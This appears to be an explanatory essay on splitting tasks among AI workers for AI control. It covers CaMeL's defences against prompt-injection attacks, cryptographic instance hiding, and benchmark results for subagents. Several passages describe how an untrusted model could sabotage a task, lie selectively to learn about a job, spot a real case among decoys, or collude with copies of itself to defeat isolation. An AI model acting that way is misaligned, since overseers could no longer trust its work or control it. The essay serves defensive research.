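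Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialists. For each of five models, they ran 949 attacks on each version of the system. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Separate CaMeL for each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
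| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from CaMeL itself, but every attack that succeeded against the separate copies passed from one agent to another in a way that multi-CaMeL prevents.

They measured usefulness partly on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written. Separate copies of CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers attribute most failures to plans fixed before the data arrived. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the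 coordinator's program continued unchanged. The totals worker in the invoice example made the same kind of error when it added yen to euros.

The tests ran without any security policies, so they measure the effect of fixed plans and divided messages, but not the effect of blocked emails and requests for approval. The software also has a known gap. The interpreter may tag a value as trusted even if untrusted text determined whether the program took the branch that set it.

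The case for accepting this tradeoff is less obvious for the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this result, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model they tried. A company might reasonably accept that risk if its assistant only drafts calendar entries, but probably shouldn't if the assistant can make bank transfers.

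### If the planner is untrusted

Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the language models can be trusted, and that an attacker can tamper only with the data that tools fetch. CaMeL makes similar assumptions, so the most capable model available can do the planning. Keeping untrusted documents away from the planner prevents them from misleading it, but does not correct a planner that is itself misaligned.

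Parts of CaMeL would still work with an untrusted model. The interpreter and the policy check are ordinary software, and they can block a forbidden email regardless of why it was being sent. The quarantined model's role also suits an untrusted model, because the design already accounts for bad answers from it and gives it no tools.

An untrusted model is a poor choice for the planner. CaMeL treats whatever the planner writes into the program as coming from the user, so the tags don't protect against the planner, and a policy can stop only the actions someone thought to forbid. A weaker model, a fixed program or a person has to do the planning if the capable model is untrusted.

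This gives the capable model the easier job. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller model in quarantine, because extracting a name from some notes is simpler than writing the program. Weaker planners also lose more performance under CaMeL. In the AssetOpsBench averages, the three weaker models lost about 27 points with separate copies of CaMeL, twice as much as the two strongest. But GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best models, still completed about half of the AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL's planner. A company that trusts a model of that strength could let it plan routine office work. For a job that recurs thousands of times, such as paying invoices, a person can write the plan once.

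An untrusted model in quarantine is most useful when reading is the hard part of the task, such as finding out whether a 200-page contract limits a supplier's liability. But quarantine only takes away the model's tools, so it would still see the whole contract and could infer a lot about the deal behind it. The tags would record that the answer came from the contract, but not whether it was true. With a trusted model in quarantine, the main worry is tampered documents, whereas an untrusted one could give a false answer about any document.

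A company could instead let the untrusted model write the program and have a person approve it before it runs. The plan for Bob's document has five steps, and anyone who reads a little Python could check it in a minute. Plans for operating a desktop computer are much longer, and the reviewer would have to judge branches for situations that may never arise.

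## Getting help without revealing the problem

An untrusted model that reads a 200-page contract learns its contents, even if it has no tools. Cryptographers have studied the opposite extreme, called *instance hiding*, in which a helper solves a problem but learns nothing about it except its size. An instance is one particular case of a general problem.

Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian set out the idea in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, which first appeared in 1987. Player A wants to know f(x) for a secret x but lacks the computing power to find it. Player B can and will compute f for any input. A turns x into a disguised input y, gets f(y) from B, and uses the reply to work out f(x). B cannot recover x from y. The roles are close to those in AI control, where the trusted party is also the weaker one.

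### A logarithm in disguise

The standard example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 5 run through every number from 1 to 22 before they repeat. The *discrete logarithm* of 8 to base 5 is the exponent that turns 5 into 8. Here, anyone can find it by trying at most 22 exponents. If the modulus is instead a suitable prime hundreds of digits long, no known method can find the exponent in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer, although multiplying and raising to a power are still quick.

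Mu and Vasudevan, in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, describe a way to get the logarithm from a helper without revealing the number. With small numbers it goes like this:

1. A picks a random number from 0 to 21, say 3.
2. A multiplies 8 by 5³. Since 5³ is 125, which leaves 10, the result is 80, which leaves 11. A sends 11 to the helper.
3. The helper replies that the logarithm of 11 is 9.
4. A checks the reply by computing 5⁹, which does leave 11.
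5. A subtracts 3 from 9 and gets 6, the logarithm of 8. (If the result is negative, A adds 22.)

The helper has seen only the number 11, which could have come from any secret:

| Secret number | Its logarithm | Random number that turns it into 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 12 | 20 | 11 |
| 22 | 11 | 20 |

Each of the other 18 secrets also has exactly one such random number, and A was equally likely to pick any of these numbers. So 11 gives the helper no reason to favour 8 over 12. A more capable helper would do no better, because the message contains no information about the secret. This makes the method especially attractive for AI control, where most safeguards get weaker as the model gets stronger.

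The helper still knows the modulus, the base, and that it is computing a discrete logarithm. The method also needs a new random number every time. If A used 3 again to disguise 12, the helper would receive 11 and then 5, and could divide one by the other to find the ratio between the two secrets.

A's reaction to a wrong answer can also reveal information. Mu and Vasudevan describe a second protocol, with two rounds of questions, in which A carries on as normal after catching a false answer in the first round and rejects only at the end, so that the helper learns nothing from being caught. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that when later questions depend on earlier answers, a helper that answers falsely may receive questions that reveal more than the size of the input. Most of the systems in the earlier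 sections build later subtasks from earlier results, so a dishonest worker might learn something about the job by lying and seeing what comes next.

### The limit for a single helper

Many problems lack the convenient structure of discrete logarithms. In *Secure Circuit Evaluation*, Abadi and Feigenbaum (1990) describe the main result of their work with Kilian as negative: A can't get the answer to an *NP-hard* problem from one helper while revealing only the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The puzzle about which scientists can join a project, from the section on recursive models, is NP-hard.

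The result assumes that the *polynomial hierarchy* does not collapse. This hierarchy is a series of larger and larger classes of problems, starting with those that computers can solve quickly. Most theorists think the series keeps growing, but nobody has proved it.

The reason for the limit is easiest to see for a scheme that asks one question, hides the input perfectly and never fails. Because the hiding is perfect, any question that can come up for one input can also come up for every other input of the same length. Somebody could therefore write down one such question and its answer in advance. For each new input of that length, some choice of random numbers leads to the stored question, and anyone told that choice can decode the stored answer.

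In the example, the stored question is 11 and the stored answer is 9. If someone wants the logarithm of 12 and is told that the random number 11 turns 12 into the stored question, they can subtract the random number from the stored answer (9 − 11 = −2) and add 22 to get 20. The right random number is hard to find but easy to check, so it serves as a short proof of the answer.

For a yes-or-no problem, this gives a short proof of every "no" as well as every "yes". NP-hard problems don't seem to have short proofs for both answers. A list of who joins the project proves that the scientists' puzzle has a solution, but proving that it has none seems to require checking a huge number of combinations. If one stored item for each input length were enough to give every "no" a short proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

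Mu and Vasudevan prove that, under the same assumption about the hierarchy, A still can't use the helper to solve NP-hard problems even if the helper learns a little about the problem, as long as the leak is small enough. They use a different proof because, as they note, the original one fails if the hiding is even slightly imperfect.

Hiding only part of the input can be easier. Abadi and Feigenbaum give the example of deciding whether a number u is a square modulo a larger number k, where k has two prime factors of a certain kind. The asker multiplies u by a random square, flips the sign or leaves it alone at random, and sends the result to the helper. Flipping the sign turns squares into non-squares and vice versa. The helper learns k but nothing about u. It can't tell whether u is a square, because it doesn't know whether the sign was flipped.

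Abadi and Feigenbaum also distinguish *hiding*, which works even against a helper with unlimited computing power, from *encryption*, which works only if some mathematical problem is too hard for the helper. Encryption can do much more. Since 2009 cryptographers have had *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, though slowly. In principle, a company could run a whole language model this way to hide its documents from whoever owns the computer. But this wouldn't do much for AI control, because the encrypted calculation gives the same result as the ordinary one. The model's answer can still depend on everything in the documents, so a model that would sabotage the task when given plain text would also sabotage it when the text is encrypted.

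### Helpers that cannot talk to each other

In 1990 Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that the limit disappears if A can ask several helpers that cannot communicate with each other. With n + 1 such helpers, A can compute *any* function of an n-bit input without revealing more than the input's length to any of them. Fortnow and Szegedy call this result surprising in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*.

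Suppose A wants to know whether two secret bits are both 1, or equivalently, whether their product is 1. (A could easily compute this alone, but the method is the same for harder functions.) In this example both bits are 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 5. A picks a random number for each bit, say 1 for the first and 3 for the second. A sends the first helper each bit plus that bit's random number, the second helper each bit plus twice its random number, and the third helper each bit plus three times its random number. Each helper multiplies the two numbers it receives.

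| Helper | Numbers received | Product returned |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| Second | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Third | 4 and 0 | 0 |

The three products lie on a curve of degree two, which three points are enough to determine. At position 0 the random numbers drop out, so the curve's value there is the product of the secret bits. A can find that value by taking three times the first answer, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. Here that gives 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so both bits are 1.

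To any one helper, the two numbers it receives are completely random. But if the first two helpers share their numbers, they see that the first number went from 2 to 3. Going back one more step gives the first secret bit, 1. The same method gives the second bit, so two helpers that talk to each other can recover the whole input.

This method turns a function of m bits into a curve of degree at most m, so it needs m + 1 helpers. Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues reduce the number to m/(c log m), for any constant c, in *Security with Low Communication Overhead* by treating blocks of bits as units. For an input of 1,024 bits, the simple method needs 1,025 helpers. Blocks of 10 bits reduce this to about 100, but each helper then receives about 105,000 numbers instead of 1,024. Blocks of 20 bits need only about 50 helpers, but each receives about 55 million numbers.

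A can also get some protection against helpers that communicate with each other. To keep the input secret from any five of them acting together, A needs about five times as many helpers, or just over 500 with blocks of 10 bits.

None of this is a practical way to use a language model. The theorem assumes helpers with unlimited computing power, and for an arbitrary function the calculation can have a separate term for each possible input. For a 1,024-bit input, that could mean far more terms than atoms in the observable universe.

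The conditions on the helpers are more useful for AI control than the construction. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) shows that as many helpers as there are input bits are enough if the helpers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. If they can't collude even beforehand, two are enough. Copies of one model belong in the first case, because their shared training can have the same effect as agreeing on a strategy. Fortnow and Szegedy show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, two helpers that each reply with one bit in a single round of questions still can't handle NP-hard problems. They leave open what two helpers could do with longer answers.

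Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991) argue in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that helpers should be kept physically separate, because helpers that talk to each other can work out the input and coordinate false answers. The basic scheme with several helpers gives A no check like confirming that 5⁹ leaves 11, so A has to trust the answers. The paper's remedy uses two helpers for each question, 2(n + 1) in all. One answers, and A then cross-examines both separately to check the answer. This works for a very large class of functions, but not all.

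For language models, fresh contexts take the place of separate rooms. Putting two related questions in the same context is like letting two helpers talk, because questions that reveal nothing separately may reveal everything together. A shared folder or a memory that lasts between jobs would also undo the separation, and a trusted process that copies one worker's output into the next worker's instructions could do the same. In the invoice example, the totals worker receives the conversion worker's results, so the two were never separate in the cryptographers' sense.

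### Code and prose have no such disguise

The logarithm example works because multiplying by a random power of 5 turns any instance into a completely random one, and A can compute the original answer from the answer to the random one. To do the same with a bug in a billing program, A would need to turn the program into a random program whose fix could be translated back into a fix for the original. Nobody knows how to do this for programs or contracts.

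Disguising the data must also take less work than doing the task. In the invoice example, the totals worker should add 600, 300 and 54 euros. Working modulo a large number, the trusted process could hide these amounts by adding a random number to each, then subtract the random numbers from the worker's total. The worker would learn nothing about the amounts. But the trusted process would have to add up the three random numbers to recover the true total, and it could add up the three amounts itself with about the same effort.

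People can remove names, comments, dates and explanations of purpose from code and prose, but what remains often reveals more than it seems to. Take the line `if a > 12570: b = (a - 12570) * 0.2`, where single letters have replaced the variable names. £12,570 is the amount most people in the UK can earn before they pay income tax, and 20% is the basic rate. A model that knows this can tell which country the program is for and roughly what it does. If the trusted process also replaced the numbers with placeholders, a worker could still find a missing bracket, but it could no longer notice that somebody had typed 12750 instead of 12570. The totals worker had the same problem when it couldn't see the currency.

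Removing the subject from a text still leaves clues in its wording. In the 1960s, statisticians attributed the disputed Federalist Papers to James Madison largely by counting common words such as "upon", which Alexander Hamilton used much more often. An editor trying to hide the author's identity would probably not have thought to change such words.

Weak clues also add up quickly. If each clue fits one person in thirty and the clues are independent, seven are enough to single out one person in eight billion. Real clues overlap, so it would usually take more. But a page of text contains many clues, and whoever redacts it has to think of all of them.

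The cryptographic technique that carries over best to ordinary work is hiding the real case among made-up ones. Mu and Vasudevan describe a protocol that does this for problems that allow a certain kind of encoding. The asker puts the real case at a random place in a list of made-up ones whose answers the asker already knows. The helper answers every case, and the asker accepts only if all the known answers are right. To pass off a false "yes" on the real case, the helper has to guess which case it is. With 100 cases, about half of them made up to have the answer "no", its chance of guessing correctly is around 2%.

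A company could similarly mix one new invoice with 99 old ones that it has already checked. But in the cryptographic version, the encoding guarantees that the real case looks just like the others. With invoices, a worker could spot the new one by its date or prices, then answer honestly about the other 99 and lie only about that one.

### What "context-poor" can mean

The cryptographers' definition shows how little a worker's context could contain if the worker is to learn nothing. The messages a helper receives must follow exactly the same distribution for any two inputs of the same length. A few lines of algebra prove this for the logarithm, but there is no basis for such a proof with a fragment of a contract, so someone has to test whether it holds.

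The definition suggests a test using two jobs that the worker should not be able to tell apart, such as a real payment and a practice exercise. A model is given the context from one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which job it came from. If the model is right half the time over many trials, it has probably found nothing useful. If it is right 80% of the time, even a short context reveals too much about the job.

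For questions with more than two answers, the baseline should be guesses made without the context. If half of a company's invoices come from one supplier, a model that has read nothing can name the right supplier half the time by always guessing that one, and editing the context can't prevent this.

A good result could be misleading. If one context in a hundred reveals everything and the rest reveal nothing, the model will be right 50.5% of the time, which looks like chance in 1,000 trials. For a payment system, those few contexts might be the ones that matter. The result also applies only to the model that did the guessing, and its successor may recognise clues that it missed. An untrusted model might not report everything it has worked out, while a weaker trusted model might not notice as much.

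A company doesn't have to hide everything from an untrusted model, and letting it infer that it is reading a German invoice may be harmless. It matters a lot whether the model can tell when a wrong answer would go unchecked or would serve some aim of its own, so those are the inferences to test first.

"Context-poor" can describe what the trusted process has removed from a worker's context, but not what the model can still infer. If a company deletes its suppliers' names from 10,000 contexts, the model may still be able to work out who the suppliers are. To claim that it can't, the company would have to show that the model guesses no better with the contexts than without them.

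## What splitting costs coding and research agents

Removing information from a worker's context only makes sense if the worker can still do its job. Developers of AI agents have measured how well models work when a task is split up, although they had other reasons for splitting it. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its context grows with every step, so developers often give parts of the task to subagents to keep contexts short or to work on several parts at once.

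*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with three published multi-agent methods and the paper's own method, SAIGE. TDAG creates a subagent for each subtask and revises the remaining subtasks as results come in. DynTaskMAS builds a graph of subtasks and runs independent ones in parallel. Graph-of-Agents gives agents different roles and has them refine one another's answers. Every method ran on the same software with at most four agents, and subagents could not start further subagents.

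Two of the four benchmarks involve programming. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, and NL2Repo requires writing a whole Python library from a written specification. Deep Research Bench II scores research reports against criteria taken from expert reports, and AgentIF-OneDay consists of everyday assistant jobs. In each cell below, the first score is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the second is for GPT-5.6 Luna.

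| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 / 77.1 | 48.7 / 54.1 | 51.5 / 52.8 | 53.6 / 62.3 |
| TDAG | 71.5 / 73.1 | 47.4 / 51.2 | 54.4 / 54.2 | 59.9 / 66.6 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 / 71.9 | 44.2 / 52.3 | 53.4 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 67.2 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 / 69.1 | 41.0 / 45.4 | 48.4 / 50.9 | 52.7 / 62.8 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 / 75.1 | 49.2 / 53.3 | 55.2 / 55.7 | 71.8 / 74.4 |

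The three published methods, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents, all did worse than the single agent on both programming benchmarks. On Terminal Bench, they also used 12% to 31% more input tokens with DeepSeek and 22% to 43% more with Luna. TDAG and DynTaskMAS beat the single agent on the other two benchmarks. Graph-of-Agents did not clearly beat it on either, but that method was designed to combine different models, and here it had only copies of one.

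SAIGE came within about two points of the single agent on programming and beat it by 12 to 18 points on everyday tasks. Its designers ran the test, so someone else should repeat it. SAIGE avoids the extra token use of the other methods mainly on input, though its designers emphasise this saving. On Deep Research Bench II with DeepSeek, it read 2% fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote nearly three times as many.

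### Where a task can be cut

Yuan and colleagues think these differences depend on how the steps of a task are connected. They treat a finished run as a graph, with a point for every step and a link from each step to any later one that needs it. Step t depends on an earlier step i if

Q(a_t | o_t, H_t without x_i) < Q(a_t | o_t, H_t) − δ

Here *Q* is the agent's expected result from taking action a_t after observing o_t, H_t is everything that happened before step t, x_i is the earlier step, and δ is a threshold. Step t depends on step i if forgetting step i would make step t noticeably worse. The researchers drew actual graphs by judging whether later steps would fail or need repeating without an earlier step's output.

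A link is a *bridge* if removing it splits the graph in two. Yuan and colleagues recommend cutting a task only at bridges, because then only one step's result has to pass between the parts. Suppose an agent compares the prices of two drugs. Finding each price may take ten searches that build on one another, but the comparison needs only the price, so the link from the last search to the comparison is a bridge. In a programming task, a decision about how to store dates may affect twenty later steps that also affect one another, so no single link separates the early work from the later work.

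The researchers published graphs of two typical runs that fit this account. In the Terminal Bench run, many steps needed results from much earlier, while most steps in the AgentIF-OneDay run needed only the previous step's result. A task can therefore have a strict order and still split well. In MAKER's puzzle, for example, each move needed only the position left by the previous move, so every link between steps was a bridge.

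Cutting at a bridge also saves reading. A model reads its whole context again at every step, so if c(x_i) is the cost of reading step i once, a single agent that takes T steps has a total context cost of

C = Σ_{t=1}^{T} Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} c(x_i)

Suppose a task has six steps that each take one unit of work to read. It splits into two halves of three steps, and the first step of the second half needs one result from the first half.

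| Step | Cost for one agent | Cost for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

In its three steps, the second agent reads 0, 1 and 2 of its own earlier steps, plus the result from the first half each time. If only the last step needed that result, the total for both agents would be 7 reads, which is why SAIGE's agents fetch results from one another only when they need them. Splitting saves more on longer tasks. By the same formula, a task of 100 steps takes 4,950 reads with one agent and 540 with ten agents that take ten steps each, if nine bridges join the pieces.

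Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases this cost. However, the formula leaves out the cost of planning the split and writing instructions for each subagent, and the proof assumes that the decomposer knows all the steps in advance and that a single agent keeps everything in its context. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates how much a single agent could save by dropping the history of subtasks that the current step doesn't depend on, and finds larger savings on longer jobs. Since a model has no memory outside its context, trimming the context before each call can isolate the model as effectively as launching a subagent. For AI control, a trusted process would have to do the trimming.

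### Why accuracy can still fall

The decomposer has to identify how the steps depend on each other before any of them has been carried out. One Terminal Bench task is to build a version of the video game Doom that runs on a simulated processor. The agent has to read the simulator's code, set up the build tools to match it, build the game and test it. In one published failure, the plan left out how the setup of the build tools depends on the simulator's memory layout.

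The build agent therefore chose its settings without knowing the memory layout. When the test failed, the build agent adjusted other settings, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the game and rerunning it. Neither had the information to find the cause. A single agent would have had the memory layout in its context from the start.

Multi-agent methods got stuck in loops like this more often on the programming benchmarks. On the other two, the single agent more often stopped too early, because it lost track of the remaining work as its context filled up. This suggests that splitting helps when a long context causes more trouble than missing information does.

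*RobotUse* (2026) describes a case where context length was the bigger problem. Its main agent gives subagents individual goals for a robot, and each subagent may need several tries before it reports back. A single agent doing everything in one conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. It also had a lower success rate, 40.8% compared with 45.0%, but that is a difference of only five successes over 120 attempts, which could easily be chance.

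Finding the right cuts is still difficult. On AgentIF-OneDay, where tasks had only 2.8 bridges on average, SAIGE's predicted bridges got an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1 with DeepSeek. This score combines the share of predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges that SAIGE found.

### Planning tasks and research tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams more broadly, and later extended the comparison to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and overall computing budget.

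The agents worked in four types of team. *Independent* agents worked alone, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator agent assigned the work and checked the results. *Decentralized* agents debated with one another, and *hybrid* teams had an orchestrator, but their agents could also message one another directly. The table shows the change in average score, from the worst type of team to the best.

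| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
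| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

These changes are relative to the single agent's score. For example, the 9.2% gain on web research means that decentralized teams scored 34.7%, while the single agent scored 31.8%. The losses on PlanCraft are also large in absolute terms, since independent agents scored only 17.0%.

In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted a wall. A centralized team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

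The fixed budget probably caused part of the losses, because every message between agents left less computation for the task. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns per task, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. A company that splits work for safety could pay for more computation and might then lose less accuracy.

The study has become known for finding that mistakes multiply in teams. Relative to a single agent's score of 1, error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not failure rates, and by the researchers' count teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Centralized teams had the lowest error amplification of the four, which is encouraging for AI control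 because they are the closest to having a trusted process assign the work and check the results.

In AI control, the orchestrator would usually be weaker than its workers. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement on BrowseComp-Plus. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when all the agents were strong. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams did worse than all-strong teams. In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than the reverse. The researchers also tested 13 mixed teams, some of which combined models from different companies. The centralized ones scored 12.6 points lower on average than comparable teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

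Adding agents doesn't reliably help. With DeepSeek on AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE's score fell from 71.8 with up to four agents to 64.0 with up to six. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used between 1 and 32 agents to develop web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight, but the total, which is what a company pays for, kept rising as agents were added. This part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight agents are better than one.

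### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues estimate that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, and coordination still uses part of the budget. This rule gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The evidence for the 45% figure is weaker than this suggests. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 combinations on six benchmarks amount to far fewer than 260 independent observations. The 45% figure comes from a term in the researchers' statistical model that describes how the benefit of extra agents changes with a single agent's score. When the researchers accounted for the similarity within benchmarks, that term was no longer statistically significant. A single agent's score still helped to predict a team's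 score, but that may mostly mean that easy tasks are easy for everyone. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

It also doesn't fit all of Yuan and colleagues' results. Single agents scored above 50 on both the research and everyday benchmarks, and two of the three published methods still improved on them. The comparison is rough because those scores count points earned rather than tasks completed. Still, whether a task splits well seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does it. Xin Liu, one of Kim's co-authors, similarly recommends investing in both single agents and teams because some tasks divide naturally, in VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*.

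Even so, the advantage of splitting seems to shrink as models improve. On AgentIF-OneDay, the single agent scored nearly nine points higher with Luna than with DeepSeek, while the best published method's lead over it fell from 12.3 points to 4.9 and SAIGE's fell from 18.2 to 12.1. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford also found little advantage for teams when they tested four models on multi-step reasoning tasks. A single agent with the same computing budget almost always did as well or better, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

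Developers who care only about performance will therefore have fewer reasons to split tasks, particularly in programming. A company that still wants to split them for AI control will have to show that the gain in safety outweighs the drawbacks. Of 1,000 tasks like those in Terminal Bench, a single DeepSeek agent would complete about 767 and TDAG about 715. With TDAG, the company would have to redo another 52 tasks and pay for 14% more input tokens. That might be worthwhile for work on a payment system, but probably not for internal scripts that a colleague reviews anyway. Research work that splits well may lose no accuracy.

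### How much a subagent needs to know

A clear specification can reduce the drawbacks of giving subagents little context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using *skills*, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. The main agent either read the instructions in its own context or passed the job to a subagent that had them in a fresh context.

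When people had written the packages, reading the instructions in the main context worked as well as using a subagent, or better, for every model. Most of those packages didn't specify what information the job required or what it should produce. The researchers then had models write new packages with step-by-step procedures and explicit inputs and outputs. One of these, which turns a security scanner's report into a list of software flaws, specifies which report and filter the subagent needs and which eight fields each entry must contain. Subagents did better with the new packages, especially with smaller models. For the stronger models, subagents also shortened the longest context on more than 80% of tasks, although total token use went up.

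The new packages came from successful runs on the same benchmark tasks, and the test covered only the 64 of 87 tasks for which this worked. Somebody had therefore already solved each task before the subagents got their specifications. This approach suits a company that processes the same kind of report every week, but it is less useful for a job that nobody has done before.

Most of these systems also give subagents a lot of context. In SAIGE's published procedure, the parent agent passes its history to each new subagent, and agents can look up one another's results. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for web research, the main agent gives subagents whatever background it considers essential. *Hermes* (2026) is stricter and shows subagents only their assigned task, not the original problem. But the model that assigns the task has seen the problem and can include any helpful detail in the instructions.

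*AOrchestra* (2026) provides more direct evidence about withholding context. On 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, its subagents received no context beyond their instructions, the main agent's entire context, or a selection from it. Those with no context failed because they lacked details from earlier steps, while irrelevant information often distracted those with the full context. Subagents given a selection did best, so withholding some context can improve performance.

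But AOrchestra's main agent selected whatever would help with the task. A trusted process in AI control would also have to leave out details that reveal too much about the task's purpose, even if the worker needs them. Its costs could therefore be higher than those measured here. In the Doom example, the agent building the game would have got stuck the same way if someone had withheld the memory layout on purpose.

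## What the cases share and where they differ

Splitting a task served different purposes across the seven cases, so their results can't be combined into a single verdict. The table also notes whether any worker was working against its users, which is the situation AI control addresses.

| Case | Who split the task | What workers did not see | What improved | What got worse | Any worker against its users? |
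|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's volunteers | Players as they went along; a staff member for the film reviews | Players could open everything but had no time to read it; judges never saw the review | Judges accepted only 1 of 25 false claims under the best scoring rule | Players solved 4 of 40 puzzles; judges rejected 14 of 24 true claims | No |
| Isolated subquestions | The model itself | The original question and the user's opinion | A user's wrong suggestion cost 9.2 points of accuracy instead of 21.3 | Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8% | No |
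| MAKER | The researchers | Other workers' reasoning and all but the last move | Over a million moves without an error | Three million answers for a puzzle that a short program can solve | No |
| Recursive language models | The root model | Whatever the root left out of a call | Much better scores on very long inputs | A few very expensive runs; lower scores on some mathematics | No |
| CaMeL | A planner that the design assumes is trustworthy | The planner never read the documents | Successful attacks fell from 57.7% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 83.0% to 53.6% | No, but the documents were hostile |
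| Instance hiding | The person asking, using algebra | Everything about the input except its size | Secrecy that holds however capable the helper is | Few problems have the right structure, and other schemes need many helpers | Only in the proofs |
| Coding and research agents | The main agent | Parts of the main agent's context | Everyday tasks, by up to 18 points | Command-line tasks, by 5.2 points with TDAG | No |

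In the experiments with models, nobody gave a worker a reason to do harm. Ought asked people to argue for false claims, but those people weren't the ones whose view was limited. Sandoval and Rushing provide some more direct evidence. They report that monitoring of an untrusted model improved when a trusted model split the task.

AI control also needs a trusted party to do the splitting, and few of the cases had one. In isolated subquestions, recursive models and most of the agent systems, the model that split the task also answered the pieces, or was stronger than the models that did. People wrote the strategy for MAKER, although Meyerson and colleagues mention that models given no strategy most often suggest the same one. In instance hiding, the asker needs only a few lines of algebra to split the problem. In both cases, people understood the problem thoroughly before they split it.

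### Long contexts and lossy handovers

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains the mixed results as a trade-off between two kinds of loss. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows, and splitting the task avoids some of them, but each handover between workers can lose something. When contexts are short, a single agent's accuracy hardly falls during the job, so even a small loss at each handover makes splitting worse. That fits the quiz questions, where isolation lowered scores by about four points. MAKER's puzzle is at the other extreme, where the job is very long and the handovers lose nothing. The paper places published results on this scale by judgement rather than measurement, so it organises them well but hardly tests the explanation.

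One of its examples is close to what AI control needs, because a person and a program did the coordinating and the capable model worked only on pieces of the task. The task involved figures for many investors in one large table. An expert split it so that separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, and a fixed program coordinated them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered the whole task several times and the most common answer was used, and 96.5 with the expert's split. The cost rose by only 16%, from $478.40 to $554.82. However, this is a single task, and its pieces are easy to see.

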